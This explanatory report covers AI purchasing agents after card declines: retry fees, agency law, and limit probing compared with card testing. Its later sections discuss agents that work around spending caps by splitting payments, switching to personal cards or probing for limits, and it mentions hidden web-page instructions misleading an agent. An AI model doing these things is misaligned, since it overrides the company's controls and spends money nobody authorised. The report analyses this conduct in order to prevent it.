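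### A card declined every hour for two days

Suppose the agent's software retries every declined payment an hour later. It first tries to make a $240 purchase at midnight on Monday and makes its last attempt at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, always at the same American shop with the same American card. The issuer refuses all 48 attempts, 47 of which are retries.

| Network and type of refusal | Attempts that incur a fee | Fee per attempt | Total |
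|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, "never approve" code | 47 | $0.10 | $4.70 |
| Visa, any other code | 27 | $0.10 | $2.70 |
| Mastercard, more than ten declines in 24 hours | 38 | $0.50 | $19.00 |
| Mastercard, advice code 03 each time | 47 | $0.03 | $1.41 |

Visa charges for every retry after a "never approve" code, but only for retries beyond the first 20 after any other code. For 47 retries on a foreign card, the fees would be $11.75 in the first case and $6.75 in the second. Under the old limit of 15 free retries, Visa would have charged for 32 retries in the second case instead of 27.

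Mastercard's daily fee depends on how Mastercard measures 24 hours. The table assumes a moving window, in which the first ten declines are free and every later attempt incurs the fee because it follows at least ten others within the previous 24 hours. If the count resets at midnight, ten attempts are free on Monday and ten more on Tuesday, and the remaining 28 cost $14. PayPal's wording, which allows ten retries in addition to the original attempt, would make one more attempt free under the moving window.

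The software also exceeds Mastercard's monthly threshold by 12 retries. All 12 are already over the daily threshold, and the published rules don't specify whether Mastercard charges twice for the same attempt. If it does, the shop owes another $6.

The two Mastercard rows can apply together. If every refusal is a policy decline with advice code 03, the shop owes $19.00 for excessive attempts, $1.41 for ignoring the advice and $0.96 for receiving it 48 times, a total of $21.37. In Europe, ignoring the advice would cost €23.50, more than the €20.90 for excessive attempts.

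Slower software would cost the shop less. With one attempt every three hours, the agent would never reach Mastercard's daily threshold, but it would exceed Visa's limit on the third day and Mastercard's monthly threshold on the fifth. With one attempt a day for 30 days, it would make 29 retries. Those would cost the shop $0.90 on a Visa card if the decline code allowed retries, and nothing under Mastercard's two thresholds.

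### Who pays

The networks charge the acquirer, because it is their customer. The acquirer or processor then usually passes the cost to the merchant. TabaPay says it passes these fees on to its clients, and Nets tells merchants in *Visa Fines on attempts to complete already declined transactions* that the charges will appear on their settlement reports, which show what they have been paid.

That arrangement suits subscriptions, where the merchant's software decides when to retry a card. If the software retries too often, the merchant receives the bill and can change the settings. With a purchasing agent, the buyer's side decides when to retry. The furniture shop could owe $19 for attempts it didn't choose to make, while the employee, the company and whoever built the agent pay nothing and may never learn of the fee.

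Even if the company did have to pay, the fees are too small to deter much. A single retry after a final refusal costs an American shop $0.10 on a Visa card and $0.03 on a Mastercard, and the shop makes a $240 sale if the payment succeeds. The fees become serious only when there are many retries. A shop that received 1,000 such two-day loops in a month would owe $19,000 under Mastercard's daily threshold.

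The shop can protect itself by refusing further attempts, but the agent may not understand why. When Stripe blocks a Visa payment because of excessive retries, its interface returns only the generic decline code. An agent that treats generic declines as temporary could therefore keep trying. A message saying that the shop no longer accepts attempts with this card would be more useful.

### Attempts at other shops and with other cards

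Both networks count attempts for each card at each merchant. This works reasonably well for a merchant that keeps charging the same customer, but an agent can move between merchants within seconds.

Suppose five shops sell the chair for $240, and the agent tries the company card eight times at each of them on the same day. The issuer receives 40 requests and refuses them all with code 61. Each shop sees only eight declines, below Mastercard's daily threshold, and seven retries, well below Visa's limit, so none of them owes a fee for excessive attempts. If the agent had made all 40 attempts at one shop, that shop would have owed $1.90 for 19 excess retries on a Visa card, or $15 for 30 excess attempts on a Mastercard.

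A "never approve" code doesn't stop the agent from trying the card at another shop either. The second shop has no record of the first shop's decline, so it doesn't know to refuse the card. According to Elavon, Visa's count for these codes covers retries at the same merchant, so the first attempt at each new shop is free.

Changing cards has a similar effect. If the agent switches to the employee's personal card at the original shop, the count for that card starts at zero. The company card's issuer can see every attempt on its own card, at any shop, but none on the personal card. The shop can see the attempts made there with both cards if it keeps records by customer, but not attempts elsewhere. Only the software that runs the agent can record every attempt.

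## When another route defeats the limit

The issuer has declined the agent's $240 chair purchase on the company card, but the agent still has other ways to buy the chair. The card networks' retry rules don't determine which of those ways it may use, because the rules don't cover whether the company wants to buy a $240 chair.

### What the refusal covered

Changing the card, amount, seller or route after a decline is a workaround only if it achieves what was refused. Paying with the replacement for an expired card changes the card, and picking a cheaper chair changes the amount, but neither evades anything.

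To tell a workaround from an ordinary alternative, the agent has to establish whether the refusal covered the card, the amount, the seller or the whole purchase. It then has to check whether the new attempt would obtain what was refused.

| What the refusal covered | Example | Workaround | Ordinary alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| This card | Someone has reported the company card lost | Using a stored token for the lost card | Using the replacement card that the company has issued |
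| This amount | $240 exceeds the $200 cap | Paying $120 twice for the chair | Buying a $180 chair that suits the employee |
| This seller | The company has barred one particular shop | Ordering from that shop through a marketplace | Buying the chair from a shop that the company permits |
| This purchase | The finance team has turned down the request for a chair | Buying a chair with any card, from any shop | Asking the finance team to reconsider |

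An agent can sometimes buy an item after a decline without evading the limit. If the issuer refused a $240 chair because the amount exceeded the cap, and a discount code brings the price down to $195 an hour later, the agent can buy the chair. But if the shop agrees to charge $199 for the chair and bill $41 for its armrests separately, the company still spends $240 on one chair, and the agent has evaded the cap.

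A generic code such as 05 doesn't show why the card was declined, so the agent may not know whether another attempt would be a workaround. A backup card that the company approved for technical problems is fine if the first card has expired, but not if the chair is over the cap. The agent should make only attempts that would be acceptable under every plausible reason for the decline, and otherwise ask. Trying once to buy a suitable $180 chair with the same card is usually acceptable. If the cap caused the decline, the new payment is within it, and if the company has barred the shop, the issuer will decline the card again.

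### The argument from the principal's will

The argument against working around a limit has four premises:

1. The limit expresses what the principal wants.
2. The decline tells the agent that the limit applies to this purchase.
3. The other route would obtain what the principal set the limit to prevent.
4. The agent has no separate authority to obtain it.

If all four are true, an agent that takes the other route spends money in a way that its principal has ruled out and nobody has permitted. It should stop and ask instead. If any is false, the argument fails, although the agent may have another reason to stop.

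The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a way to test the second and fourth premises. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the action taken. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), a teaching text, advises students to check both that the belief is reasonable and that it rests on the principal's own words or conduct.

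These rules don't bind software. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a computer program cannot be an agent in law, even when it serves as an intermediary. *The Next AI Frontier*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems. The Restatement therefore can't show that a purchasing agent has broken the law, but it does give a detailed standard for what a human assistant with the same card and instructions could reasonably assume.

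#### Whether anyone chose the limit

In the chair example, the company chose the $200 cap, so the first premise seems true. Other limits are less likely to reflect what anyone wanted. A manager may have copied the figure from another card, or a card platform may have filled in a default that nobody looked at.

A limit may be a careless default rather than a decision, but an agent can seldom tell which, because the decline code is the same for both. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces in full, an agent who knows what the principal meant should go by that meaning, and otherwise should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context. An assistant who receives a card with a $200 cap would normally assume that someone wanted the cap, unless the finance manager had said that it came with the card and didn't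 matter.

Reporting the refusal is also the better way to fix a bad default. Once the finance team knows the cap has blocked a reasonable purchase, it can raise the cap. If the agent gets the chair by another route, the cap stays the same and blocks the next purchase too.

When the bank sets a limit to protect itself, the limit doesn't reflect the company's wishes, so the first premise is false. The agent would still need permission to use another card.

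#### What the agent can infer from a decline

If the company told the agent about the $200 cap, the agent learns little from the decline, because it already knew not to spend $240. But if nobody mentioned a cap, and the agent had a card and an instruction to buy an office chair, it could reasonably believe before the decline that the company was willing to pay $240.

The decline can change what the agent can reasonably believe. Under section 2.01, authority depends on the agent's belief at the time it acts, so the agent has to reconsider before each new attempt. Section 2.02 requires the agent to consider any circumstances it has notice of, including a refused payment. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances arise that should lead the agent reasonably to conclude that the principal would no longer consent.

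An agent that learns a spending control blocked the payment has good grounds to conclude that the company doesn't want it made. "Your card was declined" is much weaker evidence, because an expired card or an overcautious fraud filter could also explain it. The second premise therefore holds in full only when the agent can find out why the payment failed. After a generic message, the agent only has a reason to doubt that the company wants the payment. Since one message to the employee can resolve that doubt, the agent should usually ask before switching cards. Switching without asking would be careless, but not as bad as defying a limit the agent knew about.

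The doubt would be weaker still if most of the refusals agents meet were false declines, which are refusals of payments that the cardholder wanted and was entitled to make. An agent that stopped at every refusal would then mostly interrupt people needlessly.

#### How often agent purchases are falsely declined

There are no sound figures for purchases made by agents, and the closest available figure covers online orders in general. Visa cites a 2026 survey by the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, in which 65% of merchants reported wrongly challenging or declining 2% to 10% of legitimate customers. Two Visa companies commissioned the survey, which relies on merchants' own figures. It also counts customers who had to pass an extra check, some of whom presumably completed their purchase.

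Several companies expect agents to fare worse. Davis Wright Tremaine predicts that merchants will use their existing fraud controls to block agents until there is an accepted way to prove a cardholder authorised the payment. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* says that banks have no baseline for normal agent behaviour and that current fraud models were trained on data containing no agent purchases. The head of Chargebacks911, which handles payment disputes for merchants, warns in Financial IT that a legitimate agent and a malicious bot look almost identical to most fraud systems. These explanations are plausible, but FICO and Chargebacks911 both sell products for the problem they describe, and none of the three sources gives a rate.

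The rate of false declines may remain difficult to measure. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* explains that a person whose payment fails usually notices and tries again, whereas an agent may give up or buy from another merchant without the buyer hearing of the refusal. The issuer and the first merchant then receive no complaint to alert them to their mistake.

An agent couldn't use even a reliable rate on its own to work out how likely a particular refusal is to be false. Suppose issuers wrongly refuse 5% of permitted payments and refuse every payment that exceeds a cap. If agents attempt 1,000 permitted payments and 10 that exceed a cap, issuers will make 50 false refusals and 10 correct ones, so five refusals in six are false. If agents attempt 200 payments over a cap instead of 10, the error rate for permitted payments is still 5%, but issuers will make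 200 correct refusals, so only one refusal in five is false.

The reason for the refusal is more informative. An issuer that suspects fraud is guessing from patterns that an agent's purchases may not fit, whereas comparing $240 with a $200 cap takes only arithmetic. The possibility of a false decline is therefore a serious objection after a fraud block or an unexplained refusal, but a poor one when the agent knows that the payment exceeded a spending control.

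#### What the limit is for

The third premise depends on why the company set the cap. The company may want someone in finance to review every purchase above $200 before it happens, or it may only want to limit how much a thief could take in one payment if the card number leaked.

Suppose the agent pays for the chair with the employee's personal card and the employee claims the money back. If the company set the cap so that it could review purchases beforehand, this defeats the cap's purpose. Finance sees the chair only when the expense claim arrives, and refusing the claim would leave the employee $240 out of pocket. If the company set the cap to limit theft, using the personal card doesn't defeat its purpose, because a thief still can't take more than $200 in one payment from the company card. The third premise is then false, but the agent is still spending the employee's money, which is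 a separate problem.

#### Whether the agent has separate authority

The employee did ask for a chair, and one could argue that ordering a result also permits the steps needed to reach it. The law accepts a limited version of this argument. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In Open Casebook's example, a driver who has to deliver a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf.

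The same text gives an example of the limits of such authority. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and the seller turns out to be someone who bullied Paul at school. The seller adds a clause to the contract that would send any claims over the bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary purchase agreement but not to accept this clause, because Paul never indicated that his legal rights were part of the bargain.

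The employee's personal card raises a similar problem. The agent may use the card the company supplied for its purchases, just as the driver may buy gasoline. The personal card is in the browser for the employee's own shopping, and finding it there doesn't mean the employee has offered to pay for the company's furniture. Section 8.05 of the Restatement forbids an agent to use a principal's property for a third party's purposes, and charging the personal card would come close to that.

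The employee could expressly authorize the agent to spend the employee's money by saying, "If the company card fails, use mine." That wouldn't amount to the company's consent to reimburse the $240, which only someone who can approve such purchases could give. Under section 8.06, a principal's consent excuses a breach of loyalty only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. An agent that asks "May I use your own card?" without mentioning that the company card was just declined leaves out such a fact.

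Authority under section 2.01 has to rest on what the principal has communicated, and the company has communicated that it wants both the chair and the cap, without ranking them. It may want the chair more, and an employee with a bad back and a finance team with money to spare might both be annoyed if the agent asks before buying. Past conduct can help show which matters more. If finance has approved three chairs above the cap this year, it will probably approve a fourth. But those approvals all came after someone asked, so they are poor evidence that finance no longer wants to be asked.

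This objection is most persuasive when delay would do serious harm and nobody answers. Suppose the last seat on the evening flight home costs $20 more than the cap allows. An agent that stops may leave the employee stranded, even though the company would gladly have paid the $20. The company can reduce this risk by setting exceptions in advance, such as letting the agent exceed the usual cap by $50 for same-day travel. These exceptions might be recorded in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, stores a user's instructions, including price limits, in a signed record called a mandate. The issuer would still refuse the payment unless the company also raised the card's cap or provided a second card for these emergencies.

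A checkout page that invites buyers to try another card shows only that the shop will accept one. The agent might treat the invitation as another justification for switching cards, but under section 2.01 only the principal's own words or conduct can support its belief that the card's owner agrees.

The employee might still have to pay. Under the Restatement's rule on apparent authority, a seller can hold a principal to a deal if the principal's actions led the seller to reasonably believe that the buyer had permission. If a court extended that rule to software, a seller might argue that the employee gave this impression by letting the agent use a browser with a stored card. The agent should therefore be more careful about accepting the shop's invitation, since the employee may be unable to undo the purchase.

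### Splitting one purchase into several payments

If the agent pays for the chair in two payments of $120, each payment is within the cap, and the card, the shop and the goods stay the same. The amounts alone don't show whether these are two purchases or one purchase split in two. American law has dealt with the same problem in government purchasing, where the main question is whether there was a single need, and in cash deposits, where the main question is whether the depositor meant to evade a rule.

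#### Government purchase cards

US government employees can use a purchase card for purchases up to the micro-purchase threshold without following the competition rules that apply to larger ones. The threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Simplified Acquisition Procedures* forbid agencies from splitting a larger requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the rules above the threshold.

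The government is rewriting the regulation, and its model text for commercial purchases, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps a shorter version of the ban. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all federal agencies have adopted the model texts, and the formal proposal covering this part is open for comment until 19 October 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for military buyers, also says they may not split requirements to make micro-purchases.

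The US Army's rule, *Split Purchases*, is more detailed. It defines a split purchase as the intentional breaking down of a known requirement to stay within the cardholder's single purchase limit or the micro-purchase threshold. The requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. The Army's examples go well beyond two payments at the same shop:

- One cardholder buys similar items from several merchants on the same day.
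- One cardholder buys similar items over a longer period, having known the total need from the start.
- Several cardholders under the same supervisor each buy part of what their office needs.
- An office pays monthly for a service whose known yearly cost exceeds the threshold.

Under this rule, two payments of $120 for the chair are clearly a split, because the employee needs one chair and the agent knows before the first payment that it costs $240. Buying the seat from one shop and the base from another would also be a split. The example of several cardholders is relevant to a company that runs several purchasing agents, each with its own card, because the agents could divide one need among them while keeping each card under its limit. Four monthly instalments of $60 resemble the service contract, since each payment is small but the agent knows the total when it signs up.

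The Army also describes purchases that only look like splits. In its example, a cardholder receives a request for $6,000 of goods on Monday and places the order. On Wednesday the same customer requests another $5,000 of goods from the same vendor, and the cardholder orders them. This isn't a split, because the cardholder didn't know about the second request when placing the first order. The two orders total $11,000, which is above the old $10,000 threshold but below the current one.

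#### Cash deposits

American banks have to report large cash deposits to the government. Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* puts the reporting threshold at $10,000 and describes "smurfing", in which a depositor splits a large sum into smaller deposits so that the bank doesn't report them.

Someone with $12,000 in cash can legally deposit it all at once, and may have good reasons to make two deposits of $6,000 instead. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes the two deposits a crime if the depositor arranges them "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The ban also covers attempts, people who help, and deposits spread over several banks. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

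Anyone may deposit $12,000, but the reporting rule ensures that the government is told, and it is a crime to prevent that. A company's cap can serve a similar purpose if finance is willing to approve expensive chairs but wants to know about them first. An agent that splits the payment keeps finance from finding out beforehand, even if finance would have approved the chair.

#### One need or an intent to evade

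Neither law applies to a private company's $200 cap, but a company can borrow from both. The cash deposit rule depends almost entirely on the depositor's purpose. The Army's definition also requires that a purchase be split intentionally to stay within a limit, but most of its detail concerns what the cardholder needed and when the cardholder knew it.

The single-need test is easier for a purchasing agent to follow because the agent only has to compare the payments with the instruction. If the employee asked for one chair and the total price exceeds the cap, the agent shouldn't divide the payment, whatever led it to consider doing so. A test based on purpose is harder to apply because it is unclear whether software has a purpose in the legal sense, and an agent might divide a payment only because that worked at another checkout.

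The purpose of a split payment still matters when there is an independent reason for the split. A shop may charge a customer separately for two parcels because it sends them on different days. The words "merely to" in the federal ban leave room for such cases. But when an issuer refuses $240 and the agent submits two payments of $120 a minute later, the timing is strong evidence that the refusal prompted the split. A company that monitors its cards can look for this pattern.

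### Four harder cases

#### An expired card with an approved backup

The company has given the agent two cards and told it to use the second if the first stops working. When the agent tries to buy a $180 chair, the issuer declines the first card with code 54, which means the card has expired. The problem is with the card, not the purchase, and the company has already said what to do in that case, so paying with the second card is an ordinary alternative.

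The answer changes if the chair costs $240 and the refusal came from the cap. A reasonable person would understand "if the first stops working" to mean that the card has expired, been damaged or been blocked, not that a purchase exceeded its limit. If the second card has a higher cap, the agent could pay with it, but the company's instruction doesn't cover that use. After a generic code 05, the agent can't tell whether the cap caused the refusal, so it should use the backup only if it knows that the purchase is within the first card's limits, or if the company has approved the backup for every kind of refusal.

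#### Two separate items in one basket

On Monday an employee asks for a $150 chair, and on Wednesday a colleague asks for a $90 lamp. The agent hasn't ordered the chair yet, so it puts both items in one basket to save on delivery. The issuer refuses the $240 payment because of the $200 cap.

The agent may remove the lamp from the order and pay for the two items separately. Different employees requested them on different days, and the $240 total exists only because the agent combined the requests. If the agent had bought the chair on Monday, nobody would have treated the lamp as the second part of a split payment.

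The case is harder if one employee asks for both items in the same message. A chair and a lamp serve different needs, and a company that only wants to cap the price of each item might not mind two payments. The Army's stricter rule treats several purchases from one merchant on one day as a split if the cardholder knew from the start that the total would exceed the limit, and its example doesn't require the items to be similar. A private company may never have considered which rule it wants. Until it decides, the agent can buy the chair, which the employee needs more, and ask about the lamp.

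#### A barred type of shop

Suppose the company has blocked furniture shops on its card. An office-supply shop sells the same chair for the same $180, and the issuer would approve the payment there. Whether buying it there would work around the block depends on why the company imposed it.

The company may have blocked furniture shops because it has a discount agreement with the office-supply shop and wants its staff to buy there. The refusal is then only about the seller, and the company wants the agent to switch shops. Or it may not want staff to buy furniture at all. The issuer can't see what is in the basket, so the closest the company can get to blocking a type of goods is to block a type of shop. In that case, an agent that buys furniture from the office-supply shop is buying what the company meant to prevent.

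The employee's request doesn't settle this, because the employee may not know the rule or may have no power to change it. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. The employee may have authority to choose a chair, while only the finance team can decide whether the company buys chairs. A written purchasing policy that lists the office-supply shop as the approved source of furniture would settle the question. Without such guidance, the agent should ask the finance team before paying.

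If the barred furniture shop also sells through a marketplace that the card permits, the agent can rule out that route without knowing why the shop is blocked. The money would still go to a seller of the barred type, and only the category code on the payment would change.

#### A fraud block on a purchase the principal ordered

An employee who can approve purchases tells the agent to buy a specific $180 chair from a named shop. The price is within the cap and the company allows purchases from the shop, but the issuer declines the payment with code 59 (suspected fraud). This seems to be a false decline. The company wants the chair, so the block doesn't reflect its wishes, and the first premise of the argument is false.

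That still doesn't give the agent permission to use the employee's personal card. The agent has authority to buy the chair with the company card, and the refusal doesn't extend that authority to other people's money. An approved backup card is a less clear case. The agent can use it if the company approved it for every kind of refusal. If the company approved it only for when a card has stopped working, a fraud block probably falls outside the permission.

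Contacting the employee first also helps catch fraud that the agent can't detect. The agent may be sure that the employee ordered the chair, but the issuer may suspect something else, such as a thief using the same card number elsewhere. The agent could also be wrong about the order. A malicious web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions from its principal, and an agent deceived this way would be just as sure that the purchase was genuine. The employee can check the shop, item and amount against what they asked for and, if they match, clear the payment with the bank or ask the company to do so. If the employee didn't order the chair, the fraud block has stopped a theft that a second card would have let through.

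## Limit probing and its likeness to card testing

After an issuer declines a $240 payment for a chair, an agent that doesn't know the card's limit could probe for it by trying $220, $210 and $199 to see which amounts the issuer approves. The agent may not be attempting fraud, but criminals testing stolen cards also produce quick runs of declined payments.

### Payments made for their answers

In limit probing, an agent chooses payment amounts that will help it find a limit. This differs from retrying a payment in case the result changes, or splitting one to fit under a known limit. Probing can lead to splitting, because an agent that has had a $199 payment approved can expect two payments of $120 to be approved as well.

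A practical test of an attempt's purpose is whether an approved payment would buy something the agent's principal wants. A $180 chair that suits the employee passes this test. The approval also shows that the cap is at least $180, but the agent would have made the purchase anyway. A $199 basket of cushions and armrests that nobody asked for fails, because the attempt is useful only for learning whether the issuer will approve $199. An agent that intends to cancel the order as soon as the payment succeeds is certainly probing.

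### How much a refusal reveals

Suppose the agent knows only that the card has a cap per payment, and that the cap is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000. The issuer approves any amount up to the cap and refuses anything above it. Each answer therefore rules out some of the 1,000 possible caps, and the agent learns most when the amount it tries divides the remaining possibilities in half. With the company's $200 cap, the first three attempts would go like this:

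| Attempt | Answer | Caps still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | $1 to $1,000 | 1,000 |
| $501 | Refused | $1 to $500 | 500 |
| $251 | Refused | $1 to $250 | 250 |
| $126 | Approved | $126 to $250 | 125 |

Seven more answers are enough to find the cap, which makes ten in all. *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so nine can distinguish at most 512, which is too few for 1,000 caps, and ten can distinguish up to 1,024.

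If the agent may make only three attempts, no method can guarantee to leave fewer than 125 possibilities, which is 1,000 divided by eight, but the agent can do better by luck. In the chair example, refusals at $240, $220 and $210 followed by an approval at $199 leave only the 11 caps from $199 to $209. The range is this narrow because the chair happens to cost slightly more than the cap. If the cap were $50, the issuer would refuse all four payments and 198 possibilities would remain.

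Three attempts reveal much more when the cap is a round figure, as many caps probably are. There are only 20 multiples of $50 up to $1,000. Once the issuer has refused $240, the agent can narrow these to $50, $100, $150 and $200, and two more attempts are enough to identify the cap. A limit of three attempts, including the original payment, would therefore not hide the company's cap from an agent that guessed it was a multiple of $50.

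Real declines can be less informative than this. Code 61 means the amount is too high, so the agent can safely lower its estimate, but the generic code 05 might have nothing to do with the amount. Probing can also spoil the results. If the issuer becomes suspicious after two refusals and blocks the card, it will refuse $126 as well, and the agent will wrongly conclude that the cap is $125 or less.

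Approvals also cause problems, because each one is a purchase. The agent can cancel the order, but the issuer may still hold the money for several days. If the card has a monthly cap, each approval also reduces the amount left to spend, which is the figure the agent is trying to find.

### Attempt limits and known limits

Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a weak way to keep a spending limit secret, but it does reduce the refused payments a shop has to handle and the unwanted orders someone has to cancel. The card networks' limits on retries don't do this reliably, because Visa probably counts a payment for a different amount as a new payment.

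A company can remove the reason for probing by telling its agent the limit. An agent that knows about the $200 limit can tell that a $240 payment will fail, so it would learn nothing from another decline. It can look for a cheaper chair or ask the employee what to do. If the limit is monthly, the agent also needs to know how much remains.

Disclosing the limit to an agent makes it easier for the agent to split a payment, but an agent that is willing to probe can find a round-figure cap in a few attempts anyway, at the shop's expense. The company has to forbid splitting whether or not it discloses the limit. Whether a decline message should state the limit is a separate question, because a thief using the card could read the message too.

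### What card testing is for

In card testing, which Visa calls enumeration, criminals make many payment attempts to find out which card details are valid. Checkout.com's *Scheme monitoring programs* explains that they use automated systems to check stolen details or discover valid ones. Limit probing is similar in that the agent also attempts payments to learn from the issuer's response. However, the agent is trying to find out how much its own principal's card allows, rather than whether a stranger's card works.

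The harm may come long after the attack. The autumn edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) analysed payment data recovered from BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, two criminal marketplaces for stolen cards. It linked between 85% and 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa attributes the delay to criminals holding on to the details until the victims have stopped paying attention.

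In August 2024, Visa (2024) put fraud losses from enumeration at $1.1 billion a year, a figure it had already used that May when announcing a tool to detect the attacks. Losses have probably fallen since. According to Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*, Visa found them 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Visa also blocked 13% more separate attacks at the network level over a six-month period, according to its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). All these figures come from Visa, which sells fraud protection and has an interest in showing that the problem is large and that its defences work.

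Networks and processors don't publish their full detection methods, but they name some broad signs. Stripe mentions speed and patterns that don't resemble human shopping. Other signs are a large number of attempts, a high share of declines and a sudden spike in activity. Visa uses a machine learning model that scores how likely a payment is to be part of an attack. PYMNTS's *Visa Adds Generative AI-Powered Tool to Combat Enumeration Attacks* describes how issuers can use this score in real time to decide whether to block a payment.

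### Visa's enumeration rule

Visa also expects acquirers to stop their merchants from becoming easy places to test cards. Its Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program measures card testing at each merchant every month. In its fact sheet on the programme, Visa defines the enumeration ratio as follows:

**Enumeration ratio = enumerated authorizations ÷ all authorizations**

Both counts include approved and declined payments. An authorization is enumerated if Visa's model has identified it as card testing. Visa places a merchant in the programme only if its ratio is at least 20% and it has at least 300,000 enumerated authorizations in the month, according to Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* and the payment processor Solidgate.

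Suppose card testers attack two merchants in the same month:

| | Large ticket seller | Small furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| All authorizations | 1,600,000 | 40,000 |
| Enumerated authorizations | 400,000 | 12,000 |
| Enumeration ratio | 25% | 30% |
| Ratio of at least 20% | Yes | Yes |
| At least 300,000 enumerated | Yes | No |
| Placed in the programme | Yes | No |

The furniture shop has the higher ratio, but Visa doesn't place it in the programme. A merchant with fewer than 300,000 authorizations a month can't qualify, even if every one is card testing. For merchants with up to 1.5 million authorizations, only the count matters, because 300,000 enumerated payments would be at least 20% of the total. Above that, only the ratio matters.

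In its autumn 2025 guide, PayPal divides enumerated authorizations by settled payments instead of all authorizations. This produces a higher ratio, because refused payments never settle. If a merchant had 300,000 enumerated authorizations out of 2 million, Visa's formula would give 15%. If only 1.2 million of the payments settled, PayPal's formula would give 25% and put the merchant over the threshold. Since Visa runs the programme, its formula is the safer one to use.

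#### Fees in 2026

Payment companies disagree on whether Visa charges merchants for exceeding these thresholds. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* lists an $8 charge in its 2026 fee table. Stripe states that Visa doesn't fine merchants under the enumeration rule. PayPal reported in September 2025 that there were no such fines "at this time", and its *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists only fines for fraud and disputes. Most of the evidence suggests there is no enumeration fee in 2026, but a merchant that uses Checkout.com should check with the company.

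Even in Checkout.com's table, the $8 applies to each dispute or payment reported as fraud, not to each enumerated attempt. If the ticket seller had 500 disputes and fraud reports in the month, it would owe $4,000, whereas a charge of $8 for each of its 400,000 enumerated attempts would come to $3.2 million. Checkout.com also describes a grace period for merchants that Visa hasn't identified in the previous 12 months.

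Merchants have reasons to avoid the programme even if it costs them nothing. Solidgate requires merchants in the programme to submit a monthly plan explaining the cause and the remedy, and warns that they could lose their accounts.

#### Programmes that can affect small shops

Honest agents are unlikely to push a shop over Visa's enumeration thresholds. If each agent made ten probing payments and Visa's model wrongly counted them all as card testing, 30,000 agents would have to use the same shop in one month to reach 300,000 payments.

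From October 2026, Visa's Merchant Elevated Risk Program assesses individual merchants in the Asia Pacific region and is meant to catch problems before a business is large enough for the other programmes. Stripe lists the number of authorizations, the decline rate, fraud and disputes among the signals, and notes that Visa doesn't publish its thresholds. According to *Scheme monitoring programs*, the acquirer has ten days to contest a finding, and if it can't, Visa requires it to drop the merchant. A few agents stuck in loops could raise a new shop's decline rate considerably, although Visa looks at all the signals together.

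Mastercard's programme for finding merchants that run scams includes a test that also depends on declines. An acquirer must investigate a merchant with more than 25 purchases in 72 hours if its approval rate falls by at least 50 percentage points, or drops below 30%, in that time.

A single agent could cause such a fall. Suppose a shop's customers make 40 Mastercard payments in three days and issuers approve 38 of them, which is the shop's usual rate of 95%. If an agent also makes 48 attempts in that time, one an hour for two days, and the issuer refuses them all, the shop's approval rate falls by 52 points to 43% (38 out of 88). The test excludes falls caused by outages and by BIN attacks, in which criminals guess card numbers that start with a particular bank's digits, but Checkout.com's documentation lists no exception for an agent stuck in a loop. The shop could continue trading once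 the acquirer had confirmed that it was legitimate, but only after a fraud investigation caused by someone else's software.

### An honest agent and a card tester compared

Speed and refusals tell a shop very little about whether it is dealing with an honest agent or a card tester. The cards and the basket tell it more:

| Feature | Honest agent looking for a limit | Card tester | Does it tell them apart? |
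|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several attempts a minute | Several attempts a minute or many more | No, except at very high volumes |
| Refusals | Most attempts may fail | Most attempts may fail | No |
| Amounts | They close in on one figure | They need not follow the price of anything | Weakly |
| Cards | One principal's card or cards | Many strangers' cards | Yes, if the observer can see whose cards they are |
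| Basket | Goods that the principal requested | Goods that nobody wants | Yes, but the issuer can't see them |
| Identity | Perhaps a recognised agent identity | Usually none, but a criminal can use an agent too | Partly |

The number of cardholders is the best clue, but not everyone can see it. The issuer of the company card sees only its own cards. It would notice ten attempts at different amounts on one card, which looks more like a thief finding out how much a stolen card will pay than someone testing many cards, so it has good reason to block the card. The shop can compare the names and delivery addresses on different cards, and the network can compare payments across shops.

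AI companies that run agents for many people complicate this. Stripe points out that one agent can start thousands of transactions in minutes because it serves thousands of users at once. A shop might receive payments with thousands of unrelated cards from the same group of computers. The use of many unrelated cards should identify a card tester, but the shop can't rely on that sign unless it can tell that each card belongs to a different customer of the AI company.

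A sensible basket is evidence that an agent is honest, but limit probing weakens that evidence. An order for one office chair, delivered to the employee's workplace, looks like a genuine purchase. If the agent keeps adding and removing cushions to reach particular totals, the order starts to look like an excuse to submit a payment.

### When a fraud filter gets it wrong

If a filter flags an honest agent as a card tester, the shop loses a sale, and the employee may be unable to use the company card until somebody clears the block. The agent can make matters worse if it treats the new refusals as more information about the limit and keeps trying, because that repeats the behaviour that caused the block.

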